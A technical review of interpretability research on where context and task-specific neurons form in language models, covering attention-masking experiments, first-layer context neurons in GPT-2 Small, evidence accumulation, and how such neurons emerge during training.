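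The order was less regular in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model. Information about pairs and analogies peaked in layers 12–16, declined, and peaked again in layers 25–33, so this model does not show a single progression from simple to complex information. All of these results measure what a classifier can extract. Bogdan did not remove any neurons, and the information may become available well before the layer where the classifier's accuracy peaks.

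Experiments that intervene in the model give more mixed results. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (2025) used activation patching to find the layers where 15 kinds of context, such as double negation, most affect the model's representation of sentiment. Seven of the effects peaked in layers 0–3 of the 12-layer model and eight in layers 8–11, with none in the middle layers, where they were predicted to peak. Complex double negation peaked in layer 1, even though it requires combining several words. However, it may involve only a few neighbouring words, so the result is stronger evidence against a steady hierarchy than against learned locality.

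*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) bears on whether early layers can use phrases that the model has already detected at earlier tokens. In one of the models it examines, layers seem to start building on one another's results from previous tokens only around layer 40. Early neurons in that model could still receive single words from far back, but they would have little access to anything the model had computed about those words, as limited combination predicts. The paper describes this pattern in only one model, so it may not be general.

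### The layer at which a model recognizes a task

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, asked at what depth a model stops needing the part of the prompt that defines the task. They gave models up to five solved examples, mostly of translation between English and French, followed by a new sentence. The labels "Q:" and "A:" did not reveal the task. From a chosen layer onwards, they blocked all attention to the examples and any instructions by adding a mask to each attention score:

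score(i,j) = qᵢ·kⱼ + m(j)

Here qᵢ·kⱼ is the usual score for token i attending to token j, before the scores become weights. The mask m(j) is −∞ for blocked tokens, which makes their weight zero, and 0 for the others. If the model still translates well, the task information must already have reached the unblocked tokens.

When blocking began in the early layers, translation quality was close to zero. A few layers further up it rose steeply, and after that a later start made little difference. The layer at which quality levelled off varied between models:

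| Model | Total layers | Task | Quality levels off at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | French to English | about layer 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | English to French | about layer 16 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | English to French | layers 15–20 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | English to French | about layer 25 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 30 | Writing code | layers 20–23 |

Sia and colleagues place task recognition at layer 14 of 32 in one translation setting. Instruction tuning did not noticeably shift this point in Llama.

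In all of these models, recognition finishes well after the first quarter of the layers, so early neurons at the new sentence probably lack a complete, usable signal of the task. But a neuron in layer 3 could still detect "Translate" in the instruction or French words in the examples, and later heads could carry its output forward. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out early task-specific neurons at the tokens that define the task.

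The near-zero scores may have a second cause. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* describes how models give very large attention weights to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean, and perform very poorly once a sliding window moves past them. Keeping the first four tokens visible prevents this. A mask over everything before the new sentence could also remove these tokens, and it might do more damage when it starts in early layers.

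The choice of tokens in such a test can change which layers appear important. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how a value shown in a prompt influences the answer of a 32-layer Llama model. Blocking attention to the value at every later token did more harm in early layers than in layers 20–28. Blocking it only at the token where the answer appears did more harm in layers 20–28. The paper attributes this to early attention spreading the value to many tokens, from which later layers can collect it. Han and colleagues tested only the last token, so their experiment could have missed most of the early layers' contribution.

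### Models whose reach is set by design

A more direct test than any of these would be to change how far back a model's layers can attend and check whether task-specific neurons then form in different layers. Suitable designs are now common, and Raschka lists Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 among the models that mix sliding-window layers with full-attention layers. But research on these designs has measured performance, memory and speed, not where task-specific neurons form.

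*RATTENTION* (2025) reduced the window from 4,000–8,000 tokens to 512 without losing performance, after adding a form of attention that takes less compute and also covers older text. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* combines sliding windows with recurrent layers, which carry a running memory of the text. It reports that larger windows do not improve performance on long texts, apparently because the model makes better use of that memory when windows are shorter. Window size can therefore change which part of a model handles distant text.

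Neither paper locates task-specific neurons, and no published test appears to have moved such a neuron to a different layer by changing how much context each layer can use. The attention windows in these models would also be too wide for such a test, because with a window of 512 tokens, a first-layer neuron can already depend on every token of a short prompt.

Much smaller windows would make the predictions distinct. With a window of w tokens in every layer, a neuron in layer L can use information from a token d positions back only if L(w − 1) ≥ d. If a neuron's activation depends on a word 60 tokens back, a window of 16 tokens would allow it to appear no earlier than the fourth layer, since 60/15 = 4. A window of 31 would allow it to appear in the second. Researchers could train several small models with each window size, keeping everything else the same, and compare where the neuron forms.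 If reach determines the neuron's layer, widening the window should move it to an earlier one. If the layer depends instead on how many steps are needed to combine the evidence, widening the window should not move the neuron once the word is within reach.

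## Evidence summed over many words, especially nouns

The accumulation explanation requires a neuron to depend on many words at once. A wider attention window gives the neuron access to more words, but a neuron that can receive 200 words may still depend on only one. The best evidence for accumulation comes from the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where hundreds of neurons appear to work roughly this way. The claim that the words are mainly nouns has much weaker support.

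### How a head turns words into a sum

If an attention head gives weight α(i) to the vector v(i) that it computes from token i, a neuron with input weights w receives from that head

w·Σ α(i) v(i) = Σ α(i) s(i), where s(i) = w·v(i)

The token's score, s(i), is positive if the token pushes the neuron towards firing and negative if it pushes the other way. In the first layer, v(i) depends only on the token and its position, so "flour" has almost the same score in every text. In later layers, v(i) also depends on the words around the token, so the score can change with them.

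What the sum measures depends on the attention weights. Suppose a head weights all n tokens equally, k of them are relevant with a score of s each, and the rest score zero. The neuron then receives

s × k/n

As in the earlier recipe example, only the share of relevant words matters. Three out of 12 give 0.25s, and so do 30 out of 120. A text consisting only of the word "flour" would give the full s, more than any real recipe could.

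A head can make the signal grow with the amount of evidence if it always gives a large weight to the first token, as many trained models do. Suppose that, before the head scales its weights to add up to 1, the first token has a weight of B and each of the n tokens after it has a weight of 1. The total is n + B. If the first token scores zero and all the later ones are relevant, the neuron receives

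s × n/(n + B)

With B = 10 and s = 1:

| Relevant words (n) | Plain average | With a fixed weight on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5/15 = 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
| 30 | 1 | 30/40 = 0.75 |

The signal rises with the count and levels off as it approaches 1. The first five words add 0.33, but the 20 words between the tenth and the thirtieth add only 0.25.

If only k of the n words are relevant, the formula becomes s × k/(n + B), so neutral words still weaken the signal, but less than they weaken a plain average. Adding 25 neutral words after five relevant ones lowers the plain average from 1 to 0.17, a drop of 83%. With the fixed weight, the signal falls from 0.33 to 0.125, a drop of about 63%.

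### Context neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small

Real attention weights are less tidy than these, because each one depends on the whole text. Gibson writes a token's weight as

α(i) = pos(i) × content(i) / D, where D = Σ pos(j) × content(j)

Here pos(i) is the weight that distance alone would give the token, and content(i) is how strongly the head favours that word. Dividing by D makes the weights add up to 1. Every word affects D, so replacing one word changes the weight of all the others. But if D is about the same in every text, each word's contribution depends only on what the word is and how far back it is.

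D should be stable for heads that spread their attention widely. If words were independent draws from one distribution, the variance of D would be Σ pos(i)² times the variance of content(i). For a head that spreads its weight equally over 100 tokens, that sum is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so the standard deviation of D is a tenth of that of content(i). For a head that puts 90% of its weight on one token, the sum is at least 0.81, so D varies almost as much as the content of that word.

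Words in real text are not independent, so Gibson also measured D directly in six of the slowly decaying heads in the first layer. With "the" as the current token, D was moderately stable within each text. It also clustered around a common value across 1,000 web texts, more tightly in some heads than in others. The three heads with the most variation give more weight to very common words such as "the" and "of", and texts differ in how many of these they contain. Program code was an outlier in two of those heads.

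These results allowed Gibson to search for context neurons using the model's weights and the values of D from one ordinary text, the calibration text. Holding the current token at "the" and its position halfway through the model's 1,024-token limit, Gibson calculated how much every token in the vocabulary would contribute to each first-layer neuron through the six heads combined:

input from the six heads ≈ Σ pos(i) × contribution(token i)

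To select neurons that are sensitive to many words, Gibson kept only those whose twentieth-largest contribution exceeded 5, so one very influential word was not enough for a neuron to qualify.

Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. The tokens that raise its input most include "UK", "favour", "labour", "whilst" and "travelling", while "favor", "color", "center" and "gotten" lower it. The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so the method can find a neuron without text that activates it. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion, computer code, military history or informal speech.

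A few neurons come close to responding to a kind of task. Neuron 453 gives high scores to "example", "following", "Consider", "Let" and "follows", which would fit a prompt that contains instructions and solved examples. The top tokens for neuron 964, labelled "Food and Dining", include "chicken", "sauce" and "delicious", but also "parking", "downtown" and "Brooklyn", which suggests restaurant reviews more than recipes. In a small comparison of tasks, it might still look like a recipe neuron.

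The labels are less reliable than the token scores. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of them from each neuron's top 50 tokens and was instructed to leave out neurons whose lists looked offensive or meaningless. Some of the remaining labels are doubtful. Neuron 1292 is labeled "Health and Nutrition", but its list includes "rivers", "apartments", "coins" and "Mountains" alongside "protein" and "foods".

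### How accurate the approximation is

Gibson's method makes several approximations. Separating the effects of position and content typically moves about 5% of a head's attention weight to the wrong tokens. The method also uses one distance profile for all six heads and takes D from a single text.

To check the result, Gibson put "the" at each position in turn, ran the model, and compared the predicted input with what the six heads actually contributed. Across 1,000 web texts, the two had a correlation of 0.9485 for the median neuron, and the prediction left about 14% of the variance unexplained. The errors were larger and more systematic on unusual text. For example, the method consistently underestimated how strongly the Bible, which has an atypical proportion of common words, would drive a neuron for religious text.

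The close fit is good evidence that these heads supply a weighted sum of single-word scores. It also suggests that word pairs further back in the text contribute little, because first-layer heads bring over single words, not phrases. Shuffling the earlier words should therefore have little effect, as the accumulation explanation predicts.

However, the check covers only the input from six heads. The neuron's full activation also depends on the other six heads and on the current token, which was always "the" in the comparison. A neuron might combine weak evidence about astronomy with a strong response to particular current words, and would then fire on only some words in an astronomy text.

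The sum also covers a limited stretch of text. Gibson notes that most heads in this layer give the majority of their attention to the previous 50 tokens. A head whose attention decays slowly therefore measures roughly the share of relevant words in the recent text, with older words counting for less.

These neurons fit the definition of a context neuron better than that of a task-specific neuron. Gibson measured what activates them, and a neuron that responds to restaurant reviews may or may not affect how well the model summarizes one. The detailed results also cover only GPT-2 Small, which adds position information to each token's embedding. Pythia and Llama use rotary position encoding, which can change how much more a head attends to one word than another depending on their positions. Gibson considers such models much harder to analyse in this way.

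### Counting dice rolls and symbol pairs

When researchers invent the training data, they can know exactly which evidence a task requires. For *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers to predict the rolls of biased six-sided dice. Each sequence came from one die, and the model had to infer which one. It needed only a count of each face, because the order of the rolls did not matter.

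Other models learned Markov chains, sequences in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next one. A model has to count adjacent pairs of symbols to identify a chain fully.

In six-layer models with three possible dice or chains, Yan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the residual stream was explained by the source and the current token together. Late in the sequence, the two explained 98.8% of the variation after the first layer on dice and 96.3% on Markov chains. The current token probably accounts for most of the variation this early in the model, so little can be inferred from the percentages alone about how strongly the first layer represents the task, or whether one layer is enough to recognize it.

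Removing the task information is a better test. Yan and colleagues took models that had seen three tasks very often and many others rarely, subtracted the directions that distinguish the three common tasks, and measured how much of the benefit of context the models lost. On dice, subtracting them after the first layer removed about 113% of the benefit, so the model did worse than if it had learned nothing from the earlier rolls. On Markov chains, the share lost on common tasks rose sharply only from the third layer, where it reached roughly 96% to 190%.

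This difference would be expected if a single layer can pool counts of separate symbols but can pool counts of pairs only with further layers. The sizes of the losses are harder to interpret because Yan and colleagues subtracted 1.5 times the task component on dice and 2.5 times on Markov chains, which may have pushed the model towards the wrong task as well as removing information about the right one.

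The models could also handle new dice if training had included enough different ones. The best prediction then uses the counts directly:

probability of a face = (times it has come up + 1) / (number of rolls + 6)

Five sixes in five rolls give an estimate of 6/11, or 0.55, and 30 sixes in 30 rolls give 31/36, or 0.86. Like B in the earlier formula, the constant 6 limits how far a little evidence can move the estimate. Yan and colleagues found directions in the residual stream that encode such counts. Suppressing these directions removed 95.8% of the benefit of context on new dice and 4.0% on the common ones, averaged over the second to fifth layers.

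Counting fails when the arrangement of the evidence matters. In a further experiment, the models read sequences with nested brackets, where a closing bracket has to match an opening one that may be far back. The number of brackets still open left 58% to 84% of the variation in the final layer unexplained, while the full bracket history left only about 3% unexplained. A model that only added up evidence could not represent this history.

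### Personas in Llama and Qwen

Yan and colleagues found a similar build-up of evidence in an early layer of a full-sized model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lists of first-person statements typical of one of three personas (psychopathy, interest in science or agreeableness), followed by "Another statement about myself:". They expressed the residual-stream vector at the end of that line as a mixture of three reference vectors, one for each persona. A persona's weight in the mixture is 0.33 when the vector favours none of the three, and 1 when the vector matches that persona's reference.

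The results below are for psychopathy at layer 6 of 32. The last column shows what a head with a fixed weight on the first token would produce if B equaled ten statements and the signal started at 1/3.

| Statements (n) | Measured weight | 1/3 + 2/3 × n/(n + 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

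The measured weight rises with the number of statements, but a plain average over a long list would not. The prompt's fixed wording dilutes a very short list, but it is only about as long as one or two statements, so it is unlikely to explain the rise between 64 and 128 statements. The formula fits at both ends of the range but rises too fast in between, so a single head with a fixed weight on the first token is too simple an explanation.

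The reference vectors also came from lists of 128 statements, so a weight close to 1 at that length is partly a result of the method. The figures are averages over only three lists.

A second experiment kept the number of statements at 32 and varied the proportion about psychopathy, with the rest about science. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with that proportion, with a correlation of 0.985. The formula k/(n + B) predicts both patterns, because the signal is proportional to k when n is fixed and grows with n when every statement is relevant.

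In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the weight rose from 0.33 to 0.955 after the first of 28 layers. Yan and colleagues argue that one attention layer can compute such a pooled summary because the order of the statements doesn't matter. They chose the layer in each model where the personas were easiest to distinguish, but the result was similar at layer 12, with weights of 0.925 in Llama and 0.88 in Qwen. They did not test whether changing these vectors would change the models' answers, and they did not look for the neurons involved.

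### Where a model keeps its summaries

If an early layer pools evidence, later layers can use a summary stored at one token instead of the original words. Punctuation marks are natural places to store this summary because they come at the end of a sentence. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-2 Small, DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) depend on full stops and question marks in this way.

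The models had to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with true, false or unknown. They did poorly at first, so the researchers trained them further on these questions until they answered 93% to 96% correctly. At each layer, the researchers then tested whether the punctuation marks were necessary by setting the residual-stream vectors there to zero, and whether the marks were sufficient by setting the vectors at all the other tokens to zero instead.

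| Model | Layers where punctuation was both necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1 of 24 |
| Gemma 2 | none |

In GPT-2, full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4. The question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers. This suggests that information passes from the sentences to their full stops and then to the question mark, where the model uses it to answer.

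Chauhan and colleagues tested the first of these steps by copying vectors between prompts. They replaced the vector at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple" and asked whether Ben was purple. DeepSeek-Coder answered as if the prompt contained "Ben is purple" a little over 20% of the time when the vector was replaced in the earliest layers, about 60% at layer 4 and about 20% after that. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it was negligible in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek-Coder, copying the vectors for the sentence's words but not its full stop worked well in the earliest layers and became much less effective around the layer where copying the full stop worked best.

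A model could not answer these questions from a sum over the whole prompt. "Ben is purple. Dave is nice" contains the same words as "Dave is purple. Ben is nice", so their totals would be nearly identical. A separate sum for each sentence would keep Ben with purple. A model could therefore use full stops to accumulate evidence while keeping track of which words belong together. The experiment does not show whether the vectors at the full stops are sums or something more structured.

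In GPT-2, other tokens can interfere with a summary. At layer 4, the question mark was sufficient when all other vectors were set to zero. But when the researchers kept the full stops at zero, accuracy fell as they restored more of the other tokens, from one in 15 to four in five. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that the other tokens dilute the question mark, much as neutral words dilute relevant ones in an average. Another possibility is that a prompt with most of its words but no usable full stops misleads the model more than an almost empty one.

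The differences between models may come from size, design or training. The extra training adjusted all of GPT-2's weights, while the other two models received a small set of added weights. The researchers also tested only punctuation in this way, so it is unclear whether removing the same number of nouns would have done as much harm. Because they replaced whole vectors, their results show where information is located, but not which neurons use it.

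### Why nouns?

A word is good evidence of a topic if it is much more common in texts on that topic than elsewhere. A suitable score is the logarithm of the ratio:

score = ln(frequency within the topic / frequency elsewhere)

Suppose "flour" makes up one word in 500 in recipes and one in 50,000 elsewhere. The ratio is 100 and the score is 4.6. "The" is about equally common in both, so its score is close to zero. Many nouns score highly because nouns often name the things a text is about. But if the verb "knead" also has a ratio of 100, it gets the same score as "flour". The score depends on how specific a word is to a topic, whatever its part of speech.

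Nouns could still supply most of the evidence because they are common. If 30% of the words in a text are nouns and 15% are verbs, and both have the same average score, nouns contribute twice as much to the sum. Removing all the nouns would then do more damage than removing all the verbs, even though the neuron responds equally to the average noun and the average verb.

Gibson's lists of top tokens are evidence against a pool made up only of nouns. The astronomy neuron responds mainly to nouns and names, such as "telescope", "asteroid" and "Saturn". But a neuron for descriptive storytelling gives high scores to "looked", "walked" and "slowly", and one for old-fashioned language to "shall", "upon" and "unto". Several code neurons respond to symbols such as "++" and "==". The noun version of the explanation may therefore suit neurons for subject matter better than neurons for style or format.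 The lists rank vocabulary tokens regardless of how often each occurs, so they do not show what share of a neuron's input comes from nouns in ordinary text.

The persona results also suggest that the evidence comes from more than nouns. One of the statements used for psychopathy is "I don't really care what others think about me", which contains no ordinary noun. If the model recognizes the persona from statements like this, it must also use other kinds of words. The labels on early units in LLaMA-2 are weak evidence, but they fit this view too, since the most common label on one task was "descriptive adjectives".

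A first-layer neuron also has difficulty selecting nouns. "Flour" is a noun in "sift the flour" and a verb in "then flour the surface", but a first-layer head computes almost the same vector from the word in both cases. The neuron could learn high scores for tokens that are usually nouns, but it could not exclude those tokens when they are used as verbs. A neuron in a later layer could, if earlier layers had already identified each word's part of speech.

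To find out which words belong to the pool, researchers would have to replace equal numbers of nouns and other content words (verbs, adjectives and adverbs) that are equally specific to the topic. Suppose a recipe of 40 tokens contains six cooking nouns and six cooking verbs and adjectives, and a broad head initially contributes 2.0 to the neuron's input. If the head weights all tokens equally and all words in the pool have the same score, the two versions predict:

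| Replaced with words from another topic | Pool of nouns only | Pool of all content words |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Three nouns | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Three verbs or adjectives | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| All six nouns | 0 | 1.0 |

Replacing nouns lowers the contribution under both versions, so the third row is the decisive one.

Deleting the words would be a worse test because it also shortens the text. Deleting ten neutral words from the 40 would raise the contribution from 2.0 to 2.7, since the relevant words would make up a larger share. Replacements should also keep the number of very common words the same, because some of the heads Gibson studied give more weight to these words, and adding more of them would leave less weight for the rest.

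In deeper layers, researchers would also need to check whether punctuation carries information from the nouns. Replacing the nouns might stop a neuron from activating even if it receives nothing from them directly, because a full stop has already gathered information from them. Restoring the original vector at the full stop while leaving the replaced nouns in place would show whether the neuron relies on the information stored there.

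None of these three studies compares parts of speech or tests accumulation against a rival explanation on the same neuron. Gibson's neurons would be a good place to start because the method already predicts how much each token should contribute. Researchers could record neuron 453's activation on prompts with and without solved examples, first changing only the current and previous words. They could then restore those words and replace "example", "following" and "Consider" earlier in the prompt. If the activation follows the predicted scores in the second test but barely changes in the first, accumulation is the better explanation for that neuron. Removing the neuron and comparing the loss of accuracy across tasks would show whether it is task-specific.

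## When these neurons appear during training

Replacing words in a finished model's input can show what makes a neuron fire, but not why training produced that response. To investigate this, researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training. By running the same tests on each checkpoint, they can see when the response appeared and when the model began to depend on the neuron.

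Suppose a neuron fires on both "how many" and "what is the total". The finished model doesn't show which phrase the neuron responded to first, but checkpoints might show that it responded only to "how many" for most of training. Checkpoints can also reveal neurons that briefly performed a function and then lost it, which nobody could find by searching the finished model.

### What training rewards first

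At each step, training pushes the score of every possible next token k up or down in proportion to

y(k) − p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability the model gave to k, and y(k) is 1 if k came next and 0 otherwise. The average of y("powder") over every occurrence of "baking" is the share of those occurrences followed by "powder". If that share is 30% and an untrained model gives "powder" almost no probability, the average push is about +0.3. The push shrinks to zero as the model's average prediction approaches 30%.

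This correction needs only the current token, whose embedding reaches the output through the residual stream from the first step of training. Bigram predictions should therefore improve early. Chang and Bergen reported this pattern in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2022). Their models first predicted from overall word frequencies, then roughly from word pairs, and only later from wider context.

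The same rule affects what a neuron adds to the output. The push on its contribution to the score of token k is proportional to

a × (y(k) − p(k))

where a is the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron is by chance slightly more active on German text than on English. A model that cannot yet tell the languages apart gives "und" too little probability in German, so training makes the neuron raise the score of "und". Even a weak sign of German is useful at this stage.

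Detecting a pair of adjacent words takes more preparation, because an attention head must first learn to attend to the previous token. In an untrained transformer, the heads usually spread their attention fairly evenly over the text, which gives later neurons a crude sum over many words. Neurons that accumulate evidence could therefore form before pair detectors. However, this argument only considers which inputs are available, and training might develop both kinds of neuron so quickly that the saved checkpoints would not show which formed first.

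### A neuron for German

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) tracked neurons that respond to German through the training of Pythia 70M, a six-layer model. To find these neurons, they collected 10,000 activation values per neuron on German text and 10,000 on English, all from European Parliament proceedings. They trained a simple classifier on 16,000 of these values to find the threshold that best separated the two languages, then tested it on the other 4,000.

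They scored each neuron by its F1, which combines two measures:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of values labelled German that came from German text, and R is the share of German values that the classifier labelled correctly. Labelling everything German would give P = 0.5, R = 1 and an F1 of 0.67. At some point in training, 229 of the model's 12,288 neurons (just under 2%) reached an F1 of 0.85 or more.

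Most of the 229 German-detecting neurons became accurate around checkpoint 10, when the model's predictions improved sharply in both languages. Their accuracy then fell steeply between checkpoints 10 and 15, so most of them no longer detected German reliably. When Quirke and colleagues held each neuron at its average value on English text, the loss did not noticeably increase in either language for most of the 229.

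The researchers do not know why the model formed so many German neurons that it hardly used. The formula above suggests one possible reason why they disappeared, but the study did not test it. Once a few neurons have corrected the model's predictions for common German words, the average of y(k) − p(k) on German text is close to zero for those words. Other neurons that signal German then do little to improve the predictions, and training can change them to do something else.

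A few German neurons remained and gradually became important. The most important one, neuron 669 in layer 3, is in the fourth of the model's six layers, so it is not an early-layer neuron by the definition used here.

| Checkpoint | Neuron 669 |
|---|---|
| 13 | F1 reaches 0.90 |
| 20 | Ablation raises loss on German text by 0.4% |
| 30 | F1 reaches 0.97 |
| 100 | Ablation raises loss on German text by more than 10% |

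Neuron 669 could identify German long before the model depended on it heavily. It affects the model's output directly by raising the scores of common German tokens, and indirectly through later layers, where some neurons continue German word sequences only if neuron 669 is active.

To study the indirect part, Quirke and colleagues selected 189 German trigrams that the model predicted well with neuron 669 intact and much worse without it. They checked that these were real trigrams by placing each one after 20 common German tokens in random order. The model learned to predict almost all of them around checkpoint 10, when the German neurons also formed. Until about checkpoint 30, ablating neuron 669 hardly affected these predictions. By the end of training, ablation more than doubled the loss on them.

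So the model separately learned to detect German and to continue German word sequences, and joined the two later. The reason is unclear, because joining them did not improve its predictions of the trigrams. Quirke and colleagues suggest that joining them reduces interference. A neuron for a German sequence might fire partly on unrelated English text, and requiring a signal from the German neuron would prevent that.

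These results cover one small model and trigrams chosen because neuron 669 mattered to them. The sudden improvement around checkpoint 10 also coincides with the warm-up period, when developers gradually increase the size of the training steps. The training schedule may therefore partly explain why German neurons and German trigrams appear at the same time.

### What the German neuron implies about triggers

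In the German case, the abilities to detect word sequences and to detect the wider context appeared at about the same time, and the connection that formed later ran from the context neuron to the sequence neurons. This gives no support to the idea that a model first learns to detect word sequences and then combines those detectors into a context neuron. But the researchers traced what neuron 669 affects, not what activates it, so detectors of German word pairs in earlier layers might still contribute to its input.

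If neuron 669 fires after 20 common German tokens in random order, it does not need normal phrases to activate it. That would fit accumulation better than the detection of particular pairs, but it would also fit a neuron that a single German word can activate. The most common German words include "der" and "und", so pooling only nouns would leave out much of the available evidence.

The growth of the ablation effect matters for all three explanations. Ablating neuron 669 at checkpoint 20 would have made it look nearly irrelevant, although it already separated the languages well. A neuron may therefore have formed for a reason other than its main use in the finished model. This neuron gained a new use during training, unlike Nanda's "vestigial organs", which are parts that lose theirs.

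A task-specific neuron could develop in the same way. It might first detect a common phrase, such as "how many", because this slightly improves next-token predictions. Later layers might start to depend on it for arithmetic only much further into training. In that case, arithmetic would explain how the model came to use the neuron, but not why the neuron responds to "how many".

### Early neurons that support grammar

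Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, studied a group of neurons especially important for grammar in early layers. For most neurons, the values of w·x over ordinary text roughly follow a bell curve. They ranked neurons by how far their values depart from this curve, measured by Wasserstein distance, and called those that depart furthest Wasserstein neurons. These neurons can give very different values to nearly identical inputs.

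Much of the difference is between negative values. One such neuron in Pythia 1.4B separates "for" from "the" although both usually make w·x negative. GELU preserves some of this difference. If "for" gave −0.5 and "the" gave −3, the activations would be about −0.15 and −0.004. A test that counts a neuron as active only when its value is positive would miss the difference.

To test whether models use these negative values, Kong and colleagues set them to zero just before the activation function and left positive values unchanged. They did this to the top 1% of Wasserstein neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. In Mistral, perplexity rose as much only when they did the same to about half of the least distinctive neurons in each layer. In Qwen, it took 20%.

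Even when the overall damage was equal, only changing Wasserstein neurons greatly lowered scores on grammar tests, which check whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Llama's first layers were the most sensitive. Changing these neurons in the first four of its 32 layers raised errors by 20% on words such as "any" that usually need a negative context, as in "nobody saw any".

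The researchers then used Pythia's checkpoints to trace such neurons in the second MLP block through training. In most of the models, the neurons that would end up in the top 1% already stood out by step 25,000, after about 50 billion of roughly 300 billion training tokens. Their weights changed faster than the layer's average during this period and more slowly afterwards. Zeroing their negative values damaged grammar more at later checkpoints.

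Accuracy on one of the grammar tests rose together with the neurons' Wasserstein distance, but many things improve during training, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that the model came to depend on these neurons. The ablation is better evidence of that dependence.

These neurons are still not clearly task-specific. Zeroing the negative values of 2% of neurons doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, so they affect far more than a few grammatical choices. Kong and colleagues describe them as general carriers of grammatical information. Their triggers also don't obviously fit word pairs or sums over nouns. The inputs they separate most are often different kinds of function words, and in Llama, zeroing caused additional prediction errors on determiners, auxiliaries and punctuation rather than on nouns or verbs.

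Shallow triggers may be common in early layers partly because those layers develop first. Quirke and colleagues cite earlier work that found a network's early layers settle before its late ones. If early neurons form while a model is still learning word frequencies and simple grammar, they may keep those triggers even though attention gives them access to more context. The layer experiments described earlier don't distinguish this effect of timing from limits on what an early layer can combine.

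### Which neurons recur in other training runs

Two models with the same design and training text will differ if their initial random weights differ. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared neuron activations across models trained from five random seeds. Only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs.

Chance therefore seems to strongly influence which individual neurons a model forms. A second run of Pythia 70M might produce a German neuron in another position or several weaker ones. Despite the low share, the models may still learn the same abilities, because the same function can be spread over different combinations of neurons. But the history of one neuron in one run should not count as a general rule, and an explanation for a task-specific neuron is more convincing if similar neurons form in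 several runs.

### Neurons that branch out from one pattern

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata proposed a general account of how neurons acquire their triggers. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. His account begins with polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things that seem unrelated. The leading explanation for them has been superposition, in which a model short of neurons packs unrelated patterns into the same neuron because those patterns rarely occur together.

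Cammarata argues that most of these patterns are related because a neuron begins with one pattern and branches out to others near it, a process he calls recursive generalization. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The letters and the phrase would look like separate triggers to someone who saw only the finished model and not this history.

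If neurons often develop this way, input tests on a finished model could mislead researchers about how a neuron formed. Splitting the phrase "do it yourself" might lower the neuron's activation and suggest that it formed as a phrase detector, even though it began responding to the phrase last. Similarly, a recipe neuron could have responded first to "baking powder" and later to other cooking terms. The fact that it now responds to many words would not by itself show that it adds up evidence from them.

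Cammarata says he has seen this pattern wherever he has looked, including in image networks he retrained. He also found that smaller versions of an image network had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, where larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. In his view, a lack of space makes a neuron's concept coarser but not arbitrary.

The Pythia 70M neuron that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven" would be a hard case, since its triggers share no apparent pattern. Because Pythia's checkpoints are public, researchers could check whether its response to one trigger developed from its response to the other or the two appeared independently.

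#### The audit and the objections

The essay also reports an audit of Qwen3-32B, a fully trained language model. Each neuron has two "poles", one for strongly positive activations and one for strongly negative ones. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

He calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages depend on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one job. In smaller sets that he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are considered. He regards all these figures as rough.

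The newsletter thezvi points out that the 1.7% Cammarata's own team at OpenAI reported in 2023 came from a different model and method, so comparing it with 90% exaggerates the change. A closer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The sampling error is only about four percentage points. The choice of what counts as one meaning probably matters much more.

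Neel Nanda's criticism centers on that choice. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times also reports a concern that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but struggle to guarantee that they have found everything.

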